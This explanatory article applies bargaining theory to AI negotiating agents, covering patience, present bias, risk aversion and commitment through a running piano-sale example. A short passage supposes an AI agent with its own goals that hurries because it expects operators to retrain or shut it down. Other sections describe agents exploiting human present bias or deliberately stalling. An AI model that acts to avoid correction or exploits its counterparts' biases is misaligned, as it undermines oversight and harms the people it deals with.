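# How Patience, Risk Attitudes and Speed Affect the Bargaining Power of AI Agents

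## Bargaining power and the traits that could set AI agents apart

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how two parties divide a gain that neither can get without the other's consent. Much of it concerns bargaining power, the share of that gain a party gets because of its traits or position. In the standard models, a party gets more if it loses less by waiting, is less afraid that talks will collapse, or can commit more firmly to a demand. Economists derived these results with people, firms and governments in mind.

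AI agents, programs that carry out general instructions with little supervision, are now used to negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists several deployments. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Alibaba's Accio supplies agents that negotiate prices for people sourcing goods. Such an agent might lose almost nothing by waiting, answer within seconds and run as many copies at once. Each of these traits would seem to give it an advantage over a human negotiator.

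### A surplus of 100

Suppose a person's AI agent is buying a second-hand piano from a human seller. The seller would take no less than $500, and the buyer would pay no more than $600. The $100 difference is the surplus, the total gain available from a deal. A price of $550 gives each side $50, and a price of $580 gives the seller $80 and the buyer $20. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) describes the same situation with a house that its owner values at £50,000 and a buyer values at £70,000.

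The disagreement point is what each party has if they never reach a deal. In this case, the seller keeps the piano and the buyer keeps the money. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the talks for another partner or another use of its time, such as a dealer's standing offer of $530 for the piano. Muthoo explains why such an offer need not raise the price. If the talks were heading for $550 anyway, the seller's threat to leave for $530 would not be credible, and the agent could ignore it. If the dealer offered $570, the agent would have to match it.

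The two limits alone do not settle the price. Both sides prefer any figure between $500 and $600 to no sale, so each knows that the other would give up whatever figure it insists on rather than lose the deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote of such situations that "there is no resting place". Economists long filled the gap with a vague notion of "bargaining ability", according to a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Modern theorists fill it by asking what each side loses while the disagreement lasts. If the parties lost nothing by haggling, each could repeat its favourite demand for ever.

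Delay makes a deal worth less to a party. Economists measure this loss with a discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a party multiplies a gain for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 50 that comes one round late is worth 45 now, and one that comes two rounds late is worth 40.5. The closer the factor is to 1, the more patient the party. The discount rate measures impatience per unit of time, so a lower rate means more patience. The factor depends on how long a round lasts, but the rate does not. A seller with a factor of 0.9 for a day's delay has a factor of about 0.996 for an hour's, at the same discount rate. Patience in this sense depends on resources as well as temperament. Muthoo counts a union's strike fund and a firm's stock of finished goods as sources of patience, because both make it easier to hold out.

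A rejected offer also carries breakdown risk, the chance that talks end for good. Someone may lose their temper and walk out, or a relative of the seller may claim the piano. How much this risk matters depends on risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A risk-neutral party is indifferent between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. A risk-averse party takes the sure 50 and might settle for 40 to avoid the toss.

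### Two models of a negotiation

Most of the theory rests on two models. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes the first, in which two parties make alternating offers. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer after a delay. This can continue indefinitely, and past offers are not binding.

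To predict the outcome, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither party could do better by changing only its own. Rubinstein used a stricter version, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which also excludes threats that a party would not want to carry out when the time came. In the piano example, the seller compares the agent's offer with what refusing would bring, which is a counter-offer tomorrow and a gain that has lost some of its value by then. The agent therefore has to offer only as much as waiting is worth to the seller. The same holds in reverse when the seller proposes. Under Rubinstein's assumptions, only one pair of offers satisfies both conditions, and since both sides can work it out in advance, whoever receives the first offer accepts it at once.

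Nobody actually waits in this equilibrium. Patience helps a party because both sides can foresee a delay and settle to avoid it. Binmore and colleagues write in their survey that "it always pays to be more patient". Whoever makes the first offer has a small advantage, but it vanishes as the time between offers shrinks, and two equally patient parties then split the surplus evenly.

The second model is older and leaves out the bargaining procedure. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other available deal should make both parties better off. If the parties' situations are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing deals that they would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome. Nash worked with utilities, numbers that express how much each outcome is worth to a party and reflect its attitude to gambles, and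 set the utility of disagreement at zero. He proved that the only rule satisfying these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' utility gains.

If both sides of the piano sale value money in proportion to its amount, an even split of the gains gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a split of 60 to 40 gives 2,400 and a split of 90 to 10 gives 900. The even split has the largest product, so the price is $550. In Nash's own example, which involves no money, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. These numbers don't show that Bill did better than Jack, because each person's utility scale is arbitrary. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would leave the solution unchanged.

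In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed how these two seemingly unrelated models fit together, so results on patience and results on risk can share one framework. They studied two versions of the alternating-offers game, one in which the parties hurry because they dislike delay and another in which they hurry because the talks may break down. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome of each version approaches a Nash solution, provided that the utilities reflect the reason for hurrying and the disagreement point is the right one for that version.

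### Changing one trait at a time

The claims about bargaining power are comparative statics, which means they describe how the outcome changes when one feature of a model changes and the rest stay fixed. In Muthoo's example, a house sells for £60,000 when buyer and seller are equally impatient. If the buyer is desperate for a home and the seller is in no hurry, the price rises to around £69,000, which gives the seller nearly the whole surplus. Greater risk aversion also weakens a party's position when talks may break down, because the party more afraid of breakdown gives up more to avoid it. In both cases only the difference between the parties matters, so two very patient parties split the surplus as evenly as two impatient ones.

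Replacing a human buyer with an agent could change several features at once, which is a good reason to take them separately first.

Patience is the obvious trait that could set AI agents apart. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that classic bargaining models assume impatience because people's time and attention are scarce, whereas an agent mainly uses computing power. It could start haggling over a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep at it. But the person it bargains for may still be impatient. An owner who has promised a child a piano by Saturday loses something by waiting, even if the software costs little to run.

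AI agents could also differ from people in how consistent their preferences are over time. People often show present bias, which means they give extra weight to immediate payoffs, so their preferences change as a date approaches. A seller may plan on Monday to hold out until Friday, then accept a poor offer on Wednesday. A program could in principle apply the same discount rate every day, but language models learn from human writing and may have picked up present bias from it.

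An AI agent might also have a different attitude to risk from a person's. Someone who wants a particular piano will be disappointed to lose it, but a firm whose agents conduct ten thousand small negotiations can focus on the average result and let some negotiations fail. The firm therefore has reason to instruct its agents to be nearly risk-neutral. Designers may have to choose an agent's attitude to risk in any case. Economic theory usually takes an agent's preferences as given, but *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) observes that people who build AI systems must specify what those systems maximize.

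It is less clear who gains from speed. Software can answer an offer almost immediately, and faster exchanges shrink the first proposer's advantage. If parties could make a first offer binding, the quicker one would win outright. But Schelling noticed that a party known to be unreachable can also have the advantage, because no message from the other side can deter it from committing.

Commitment may be where software differs most from people. A human who says "this is my last offer" can usually change their mind, and the other side knows it. The revocation cost, which is what a party loses by backing down from a committed position, makes such a statement believable. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise the possibility that agents could read each other's source code and act on what they find there. A rule against paying more than $520 would then be visible in the program,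 though the human seller of the piano may have no way to inspect it.

Last, software can be copied at negligible cost. One buyer's agent can talk to forty piano sellers on the same afternoon without getting tired, while each seller deals with one or two buyers. This may improve the agent's outside option, meaning what it can get elsewhere, but it does not change the agent's preferences.

All of these are hypotheses. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so developers do not set its discount factor directly, and nobody can read its preferences off the model. Hadfield and Koh judged in 2025 that there was not enough evidence on how AI agents behave to treat them as textbook economic agents. They also warned that an agent built to pursue a goal may not be pursuing it. Researchers therefore have to measure whether an agent is patient or risk-neutral. Even an agent with these traits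 may not gain a bargaining advantage from them. Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, but a seller who mistakes the agent for an ordinary hurried buyer has no reason to concede anything to its patience.

### For whom the agent bargains

The piano buyer's agent has a principal, the person or firm for whom it negotiates. People delegated bargaining long before software existed, and Schelling described two ways that doing so can strengthen a bargainer. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see that they are. Or the agent can have its own incentives, as in Schelling's example of a motor insurer, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it covers because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

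According to Hadfield and Koh, a common theme of the later literature is that principals often like to delegate to someone less desperate for a deal than they are. A principal who hires a human must choose from the people available, but could in theory specify the temperament of a software agent. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish economic patience, which reflects the principal's real cost of delay, from strategic patience, which is the discount factor that the agent acts on or is told to use. For example, the buyer who needs a piano by Saturday can instruct an agent to behave as if any month would do.

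An agent that pursued its own goals would have no owner with a deadline, so its discount factor would depend on its own prospects. It would not necessarily be patient, since it would have good reason to hurry if it expected its operators to retrain it or switch it off next week. Most of the evidence so far concerns agents that work for someone, and results about a buyer's instructions may not apply to an agent with its own goals.

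### Traits and skill

A party can also do well through negotiating skill, which includes reading the other side correctly, arguing persuasively and not agreeing to a price above its own limit. The formal theory leaves this skill out. Nash assumed two people "equal in bargaining skill", and Binmore and colleagues exclude questions about how to improve one's skills from their subject. Schelling doubted that intelligence or skill in debate is generally an advantage, since a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as a truly stubborn one.

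Skill clearly matters in practice, and it is easy to mistake for a trait. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four parallel markets, people were randomly assigned either the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Across all four, for the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Skill is the natural explanation for the gap between the models, since nobody had given them different costs of delay, but impatience is also possible. A model that settles too early because it argues badly would get much the same prices as one that settles early because it acts impatiently.

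Liang and Xu's experiments separate patience from capability better, because they state each side's discount factor in the prompt and vary it independently of the model. Across 9,840 negotiations between language models, the more capable models lost less of the surplus and hardly ever accepted a contract at a loss. The division of the surplus depended mostly on the stated patience, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experimental design produced. Capability, the buyer's type and the choice of first proposer accounted for the rest. These shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor. Patience was also an instruction known to both sides, so the results apply to models told how patient to be and leave open how patient they would be without the instruction.

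## Patience and present bias in alternating-offers theory

Rubinstein's alternating-offers model lets us calculate exactly how much a bargainer gains from patience. In the piano sale, suppose the buyer's agent has a discount factor of 0.99 per round, the human seller has a factor of 0.90, and each side knows both numbers. If the surplus is 100, the agent gets more than 90. This result follows from two short equations.

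### Two indifference conditions

Let x be the share the agent keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share it receives when the seller makes the offer. If the agent opens, the seller can accept 100 − x or refuse. If the seller refuses, it proposes next and keeps 100 − y one round later, which is worth 0.90 × (100 − y) now. The agent offers exactly this much, leaving the seller indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the first condition is 100 − x = 0.90 × (100 − y).

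The second condition comes from the same comparison with the roles reversed. If the agent refuses the seller's offer, it gets x one round later, which is worth 0.99x now, so y = 0.99x. Substituting this into the first condition gives 100 − x = 90 − 0.891x, so x = 10/0.109, or about 91.7. The agent gets about 92 if it makes the first offer and about 91 if the seller does, so the piano sells for roughly $508 or $509, respectively.

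For a surplus of 1 and any pair of discount factors, the same steps give the first proposer a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's factor and δ₂ the responder's. With factors of 0.99 and 0.90, the agent loses 1 percent of its gain in each round of delay and the seller loses 10 percent. This tenfold difference gives the agent most of the surplus, even though the two factors look close. If both sides had a factor of 0.90, the first proposer would get only about 53 percent.

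The two conditions describe an equilibrium in which each side makes the same offer whenever its turn comes. They don't rule out other equilibria, in which offers depend on what happened earlier in the talks. Binmore and colleagues reproduce a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no others exist. The proof narrows the range of possible outcomes until only one remains. In the piano example, an opening agent can never get more than 100. Since 100 a round later is worth 99 to the agent now, a seller who opens can always win agreement by offering 99 and keeping 1. Getting that 1 a round later is worth 0.9 to the seller, so an opening agent can get at most 99.1. Repeating the argument from 99.1 lowers the agent's maximum to 98.3, then to 97.6, and eventually to 91.7. The same reasoning raises the agent's minimum from zero to 10, then to 18.9, and eventually to 91.7 as well.

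### Very frequent offers

As the time between offers shrinks, both discount factors move towards 1. If a party's discount rate is r per year and a round lasts a small fraction t of a year, delay reduces the value of that party's gain by a fraction of about rt per round. The numerator of the formula is then about r₂t and the denominator about (r₁ + r₂)t. The t cancels out, so each side's share equals the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which gives the first proposer r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

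The split depends only on the ratio of the two sides' discount rates. If the agent's annual rate is 1 percent and the seller's is 10 percent, the agent gets about $91 of a $100 surplus and the seller about $9, whether a round lasts an hour or a second. At this split, a year's delay would cost each side about 91 cents, which is 1 percent of the agent's share and 10 percent of the seller's.

This is the model's least credible prediction, because as rounds get shorter, the loss from delay that is supposed to produce the split almost vanishes while the split stays the same. With one-second rounds, a refusal costs each side of the piano sale about three millionths of a cent. The seller gives up $91 of a $100 surplus because of such losses, added up over an endless series of rounds that never take place. For the prediction to hold, both parties have to know the losses exactly, respond to them,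 and be sure that the other does too. A small fixed burden per round, such as the effort of reading a message, would far outweigh them.

The smallest unit of money also affects the theory's prediction. Binmore and colleagues consider two parties who divide a dollar into whole cents and have a common discount factor above 0.99, so that a round's delay costs less than a cent. Any division of the dollar can then be an equilibrium. Suppose both sides expect the seller to get 40 cents. The seller will refuse an offer of 39, because waiting a round for 40 costs less than the missing cent. The same reasoning supports 10 cents or 90. Binmore and colleagues did not think this undermined Rubinstein's result, since in their judgement people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of impatience. That is reasonable for haggling with days between offers, but much less so for software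 that exchanges offers every second, where a round's delay costs far less than the smallest unit of price.

The prediction is more believable when refusing an offer causes a loss that people notice, such as a week's rent or a missed delivery slot. The 91 to 9 split for one-second rounds requires both a patient agent and a human who concedes almost everything to avoid losses too small to feel.

### Being believed patient

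The derivation assumes that each side knows the other's discount factor. *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (Rubinstein, 1985) drops this assumption for one side. The first player does not know which of two types the second player is. Within the class of equilibria that Rubinstein examined, there is typically only one, and it depends on the first player's initial beliefs about the second.

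In the piano example, the seller's belief about the buyer's patience could greatly change the opening offer. Suppose the seller has a discount factor of 0.90 and moves first. If the seller is sure that the buyer has the same factor, the seller offers the buyer 47. If the seller is sure that the buyer's factor is 0.99, the offer rises to 91. A seller who is unsure must weigh the extra profit from a low offer against the chance that a patient buyer will refuse it. If the buyer seems likely enough to be patient, the safer choice is the generous offer, which an impatient buyer would also receive.

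A party can therefore benefit from seeming patient in the same way as from being patient. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) cites several later models in which a party gains from being perceived as more patient. A message such as "I can wait" is weak evidence of patience, since a hurried buyer also has reason to send it. Refusing a fair offer is better evidence, because the hurried buyer loses proportionally ten times as much from a round's delay.

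An AI agent might get this benefit from its reputation alone. A seller who assumes that AI agents are patient may concede to one whose owner needs the piano by Saturday. An agent that a seller mistakes for a busy person would have to show its patience by waiting.

### Present bias

So far each party has discounted every round by the same factor. Economists usually represent present bias with a small change to this, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate payoff has full weight, and a payoff t rounds away has weight βδᵗ, where δ is the ordinary discount factor. The factor β, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every later payoff, and a party with β equal to 1 has no present bias.

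With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, a gain of 100 is worth 69.3 if it comes one round late, 68.6 if two rounds late and 67.9 if three. The first round of delay reduces the value by about 31, and each later round reduces it by less than 1. An agent that plans to hold out in a future round can therefore abandon the plan when that round arrives, because waiting one more round is then the first round of delay.

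In the alternating-offers game, a present-biased party who is aware of their bias bargains with a discount factor of βδ. This is because each equilibrium offer is just good enough for the responder to accept, and the responder compares a deal now only with a deal in the next round, so the weights on longer delays don't matter. Kodritsch (2012), in *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, warns that a discount factor estimated from long-term choices may therefore be the wrong one for predicting how someone bargains, since a person who saves patiently for retirement can still be a very impatient negotiator.

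Present bias has a large effect on the split. If both sides have a δ of 0.99 and neither has present bias, the opening agent gets 50 percent. If the human has a β of 0.7, the human's factor for one round falls to 0.693, and the opening agent gets (1 − 0.693)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.693), or about 98 percent. A human who opens gets about 3 percent. Even a mild bias, with β at 0.95, gives the opening agent 86 percent. The split again depends on the ratio of the losses per round, so a party that loses 1 percent has a great advantage over one that loses 6 percent. An agent with the same bias as the human would lose this advantage. If both have a β of 0.7, whichever side opens gets 59 percent.

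The figure of 98 depends on applying β to a one-round delay, however short the round is. A seller would then value $50 one second from now at about $35, which nobody does. The model makes sense only if a refusal delays the payoff beyond what the person experiences as the present.

Kim and colleagues distinguish the time that talks take from the time by which a refusal postpones payment, which the standard model treats as a single delay. Suppose that an agent and a human exchange offers within a few minutes, but every refusal postpones payment by a week. The human makes all the decisions on the same afternoon, so only the first refusal gives up immediate money. Later refusals postpone a payment that is already in the future, which reduces its value by the ordinary 1 percent. With δ at 0.99 and β at 0.7, an agent that makes the first offer gets 65, well short of 98. If the human makes the first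 offer, the bias has no effect and the human gets 50. The agent gets the full 98 only if the talks are slow enough that the human is tempted by immediate money again in every round.

### When delay can appear

Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, proved that present bias alone does not cause long delays or unpredictable outcomes, even though it makes people's preferences change over time. The proof allows strategies to depend on the history of the talks in any way. It requires only a weak form of present bias, in which people discount a one-round delay at least as heavily when it starts now as when it starts later. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting meets this condition, and so does ordinary discounting at a constant rate. If both sides meet it, there is one equilibrium, its offers do not depend on history, and the parties agree at once. The theory therefore predicts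 a single split between a human with present bias and an AI agent with a constant discount rate.

Certain violations of the condition lead to several equilibria, some with delayed agreement and gradually rising offers. Kodritsch's 2012 paper, an earlier version of the same work, illustrates this with two players, Od and Eve, who are dividing a dollar. Od discounts payoffs by a constant factor of 10/11 per round. Waiting one round reduces a payoff's value to Eve by only 1 percent, but a payoff two or more rounds away is worth nothing to her. In the ordinary equilibrium, Od first offers Eve 90 cents, and she accepts.

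In another equilibrium, Od demands the whole dollar and Eve agrees. Both expect that if she refused, she would demand everything in round two, he would refuse, and they would settle in round three with 90 cents for her. In round two she would prefer to wait for the 90 cents, which would then be only one round away. Making an offer Od would accept would leave her about 9 cents, because he would expect to get the whole dollar in round three if he turned it down. But in round one the 90 cents are two rounds away and worth nothing to her, so she accepts Od's demand. She would like to commit in round one to settling for the 9 cents in round two, but she cannot. If Eve makes the first offer instead, similar expectations delay the agreement.

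Od's threat works because Eve minds the second round of delay more than the first. A present-biased party minds the first round of delay most, so the prospect of further delay doesn't strengthen the threat enough to sustain such an outcome.

Eve's preferences are deliberately extreme, but milder versions may be common. *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent* (Kodritsch, 2013) reports that some experiments with money found that people became more impatient, not less, after a first short delay, while others supported a constant discount rate. The evidence for present bias was stronger when people chose between things they would actually consume or do. A piano seller's present bias may therefore depend on whether the cash will go into savings or pay for dinner that evening.

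### Naive and sophisticated bargainers

Schweighofer-Kodritsch assumes that people are sophisticated, which in this literature means they correctly foresee their own present bias. A naive person has the same bias but expects to be free of it from tomorrow on. Akin (2005) compared the two types in *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games*, and in one version of the theory the naive person does better.

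Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.99, the human has a δ of 0.99 and a β of 0.7, and the agent makes the first offer. A sophisticated human gets about 2 out of 100, because they know they will be just as eager for immediate money tomorrow and would gain little by refusing. A naive human expects to be as patient as the agent tomorrow and to get 50, which is worth 0.693 × 50, or about 35, today. The agent therefore offers 35 to get a deal, because the human's mistaken confidence has the same effect as a better alternative to the offer.

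If the naive human opens, agreement takes an extra round. The human offers the agent about 50 and expects it to accept. The agent knows it can get 65 by making the next offer, so it refuses and offers the human 35, which the human accepts. Two naive people never agree in this model. Each refuses the other's offers, hoping for a better deal next time, and neither learns from the refusals.

The naive person's advantage depends on the assumption that naive people expect their opponent to share their optimistic view of their own future selves. Akin also worked out a second version, in which each side takes the other's actual strategy as given, and the naive person gets the same 2 as the sophisticated one.

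Learning can remove the advantage too. Suppose a single rejection teaches the naive human about their present bias. An agent making the opening offer could settle at once and keep 65, but it does better by making an unacceptable offer, waiting for the refusal, and then accepting 97 from the human, who now expects little. In a version with gradual learning, the time-consistent party prolongs the talks until the gain from further learning no longer outweighs the loss from delay. This is one of the few models in which a patient agent has a reason to stall, and that reason grows stronger with the agent's patience. It is unclear how often this would apply. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* (2023) notes that people seem to learn about their own present bias slowly or not at all.

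### Cash now, terms later

Present bias affects a decision only when the decision trades something immediate against something later. An agent could exploit this by moving the other side's benefits earlier and its burdens later. Suppose the piano buyer's agent offers to add $40 to today's payment if the seller agrees to pay $50 for delivery and tuning next month. A seller with a β of 0.7 treats the future bill as about $35, so the seller accepts and loses $10. If asked a week earlier, the same seller would have refused, because both amounts would have been in the future and β would have reduced them equally.

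Lu (2016), in *Self-control and bargaining*, studied parties who divide a stream of payoffs over time and so can trade early money against later money. A small advantage in self-control can bring a large advantage in payoff. According to *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments*, Lu had in mind real contracts such as payday loans, credit card agreements, and employment contracts with signing bonuses and non-compete clauses. Payday borrowers who are naive about their present bias may underestimate what repayment will cost them, a possibility that *Are High Interest Loans Predatory* (2020) examined with a large lender.

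Paying early can also save a deal that both sides want. *Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* gives the example of a surplus of 1,000 and a person who must spend effort worth 100 today to evaluate an offer that pays later. A time-consistent person would accept a later payment of 100, but someone with a β of 0.8 needs 125. A proposer who doesn't know about the bias offers 100, is refused and loses the 900 they would have gained, while the person who refused loses nothing. The proposer could avoid the refusal by adding 25 to the later payment, but adding 20 today would also be enough. An agent that assumes every human discounts consistently may therefore lose good deals as well as miss chances to exploit people.

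The same bias makes people put off effort that would strengthen their position. Suppose the seller considers the effort of getting a dealer's offer for the piano equivalent to losing 100, and each day of delay adds a loss of 10. With a β of 0.9, the seller treats tomorrow's total loss of 110 as equivalent to only 99 today, so they postpone the visit. They face the same choice the next day, and may reach the end of the talks without the outside option they meant to have.

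Present bias has no effect on bargaining when everything in a deal comes later. Suppose payment and delivery always follow a month after the parties agree. Refusing an offer then only moves the seller's payment from one future date to a later one. Because β reduces the value of both payments equally, refusing lowers that value by only the ordinary 1 percent, and the opening agent gets 50 instead of 98. A sophisticated seller therefore has good reason to ask for this delay before negotiating the price.

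## Risk aversion in theory

A seller who has arranged to be paid next month cannot be tempted by immediate cash, but may still make concessions to an AI agent for fear that the talks will collapse. A risk-neutral agent does not have this fear and will risk losing a deal whenever the possible improvement is large enough.

### The cost of being risk-averse

Nash's solution gives the amount the seller loses by being risk-averse. Suppose the agent's utility equals its gain, and the seller's utility equals the seller's gain raised to a power a between 0 and 1, where a lower a means more risk aversion. If a is 0.5, the seller's utility is the square root of the gain, so a coin toss for 100 or nothing is worth only as much to the seller as a sure 25.

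If the seller gets a share y of the surplus, the Nash product is (1 − y) × yᵃ, which is largest when y = a/(1 + a). If a = 0.5, the seller gets one third of the surplus, so the piano sells for about $533 instead of $550. If the seller is less risk-averse, with a = 0.8, the seller gets 44 percent.

The even split no longer has the largest product of utilities. If one dollar moves from the seller to the agent, the agent's utility rises by 2 percent, from 50 to 51. The seller's money falls by 2 percent, but the seller's utility, which is the square root of that money, falls by only about 1 percent, so the product rises. Moving more money to the agent keeps raising the product until the agent has twice as much as the seller.

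*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through the same example and compares Nash's rule with a rival one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives both parties the same fraction of their highest possible utility. Under that rule the seller gets 38 percent, so the seller still loses, but less than under Nash's rule.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that replacing a bargainer with a more risk-averse one benefits the opponent, whoever the opponent is. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate this result in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. It holds under both rules when the deal itself involves no risk, as with a fixed price. In *Risk properties*, Peters (1992) found it surprising that almost all bargaining solutions have this property.

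The theorem requires the party to be more averse to every gamble. Rausser and Simon showed that the result no longer holds if this condition is relaxed slightly. For any bargainer, there is another who is more averse to all gambles except those that may end in breakdown or a comparably bad deal, and who gets more against every opponent. Under Nash's rule, a party's share depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to it compared with the whole gain the party would risk to get it. Someone who dislikes risky investments is not necessarily a soft bargainer, so a general questionnaire about risk may be a poor guide to how someone bargains.

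The formula a/(1 + a) also considers the gain from the piano in isolation. Suppose the seller has savings of $50,000 and judges every outcome by the logarithm of their total wealth. The logarithm is almost a straight line over a range of $100, so the seller's share falls by only about one cent. If the surplus were as large as the savings, as it might be with a house, the seller would get about 45 percent. This kind of risk aversion therefore matters in small deals only if people judge each deal on its own.

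### A refusal as a gamble

The breakdown model that Binmore and colleagues published in 1986 explains why the seller gives way, which Nash's formula does not. In this model, the bargainers lose nothing from waiting itself, but every refusal carries a fixed risk that the talks break down. Refusing an offer is therefore a gamble between a better deal and no deal.

Suppose this chance is 10 percent, breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, and the agent makes the first offer. If the seller refuses and the talks survive, the seller makes the next offer and keeps about 37. A 90 percent chance of 37 is worth about 33 on average, but the square-root seller values it the same as a sure 30. The agent therefore offers 30 and keeps 70. The seller's risk aversion also weakens its position when it makes the first offer. The agent would keep 70 in the next round if it refused and the talks survived, so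 the seller has to offer it 90 percent of that, or 63.

As the chance of breakdown shrinks, the agent's share approaches the two thirds it gets in Nash's solution, regardless of who makes the first offer. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is as bad as a certain loss of about 2 percent of the gain for the square-root seller, and 1 percent for the agent. The split depends on the ratio of these losses, just as it depends on the ratio of discount rates when the parties settle to avoid delay.

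The seller accepts a lower price to avoid a gamble that never takes place, because the parties agree at once. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, built a simple model in which talks do sometimes fail. Each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share if the talks succeed but makes failure more likely. In Rasmusen's first example, talks between two identical parties fail half the time, and otherwise the parties split the surplus evenly. In this model too, the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share.

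### Fear of breakdown and dislike of delay

A person can dislike gambles but not mind waiting. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues therefore derive the utilities in the breakdown model from the parties' attitudes to risk, and the utilities in the delay model from their attitudes to time.

Suppose the square-root seller and the agent would each give up 1 percent of a payment to get it a day sooner. If each refusal just delays the deal by a day, they split the surplus almost evenly, because neither has to gamble. If the only danger is that talks break down, the seller gets about a third. Using the square root in the delay model with a discount factor of 0.99 would give the wrong answer, because it implies that the seller would give up 2 percent for each day instead of 1.

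*On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* (Kohlscheen and O'Connell, 2008) gives a counterexample to the standard result that risk aversion reduces a party's share. In its delay model, a more risk-averse utility function raises a party's share from a starting point of 2 percent. But the game involves no gambles. The shape of the function affects the share by changing how much the party would give up to avoid delay, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of fear of breakdown.

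Most negotiations involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. Binmore and colleagues account for both by raising each party's utility gain in the Nash product to the power 1/(λ + r), where r is the party's yearly discount rate and λ is the yearly rate at which talks break down. Suppose both parties value money in proportion to its amount and get nothing after a breakdown, and the discount rates are 1 percent for the agent and 10 percent for the seller. The agent's share is then 91 percent if there is no risk of breakdown, but 52 percent if the talks would collapse after a year on average. Patience therefore matters little in talks that could collapse within days.

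The disagreement point also changes, from what each party has while talks continue forever, when delay is the only pressure, to what each has after talks break down, when breakdown is the main danger. If a breakdown would send the piano seller to a dealer who pays $530, the seller starts from a gain of $30, and two risk-neutral parties settle at $565. If the seller only threatened to visit the same dealer, the price would not change.

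### Dislike of risk or diminishing value of money

The square root in the seller's utility function reflects both a dislike of gambles and the declining value of each extra dollar. The seller may do badly in Nash's solution only because of the declining value of money. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, separated the two effects using a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari. In this theory, people value money in proportion to its amount, and risk-averse people give less weight to the chance of a good outcome. They might treat a 90 percent chance of a gain as if it were 81 percent.

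Under Yaari's theory, Nash's solution gives two risk-averse parties equal shares, however averse each is. The deal contains no gamble, so their attitudes to gambles make no difference. The same is true of the alternating-offers game with delay. But when Volij and Winter added a chance of breakdown after each refusal, greater risk aversion again reduced a party's share. A seller who treats a 90 percent chance as 81 percent values the refusal in the earlier example at 0.81 × 37, or about 30, as the square-root seller does. The standard result is therefore more secure when a refusal could end the talks than when it rests only on the shape of a utility function.

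### When the deal itself is a gamble

So far, the only risk has come from refusing a deal. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that may leave a party worse off than if it had made no agreement. The more risk-averse that party is, the better the terms must be for it to accept.

Suppose an agent and a human have a joint claim to a $100 prize that they cannot divide. They can agree on a lottery to decide who gets it, and if they fail to agree, each receives $25. Two risk-neutral parties would toss a fair coin. Each needs at least a 25 percent chance of winning to match the sure $25, and they split the other 50 percentage points equally. But a human with square-root utility needs a 50 percent chance, which leaves only 25 points to split. Nash's solution splits these equally, so the human has a 62.5 percent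 chance of winning and the agent has a 37.5 percent chance.

The human's risk aversion costs the agent $12.50 on average, but it does not make the human better off, because the better odds compensate for bearing a risk. This human values a 62.5 percent chance of $100 the same as a sure $39, whereas a risk-neutral person would value a fair coin toss for the same $100 at $50.

The agent can compensate for the human's attitude to risk only if it knows what that attitude is. According to *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022), all standard solutions favour the more risk-averse party in such a lottery when both attitudes are known. If the attitudes are private but everyone knows that both parties prefer a fair coin toss to no deal, any symmetric procedure that leaves no gains unused must give them equal chances.

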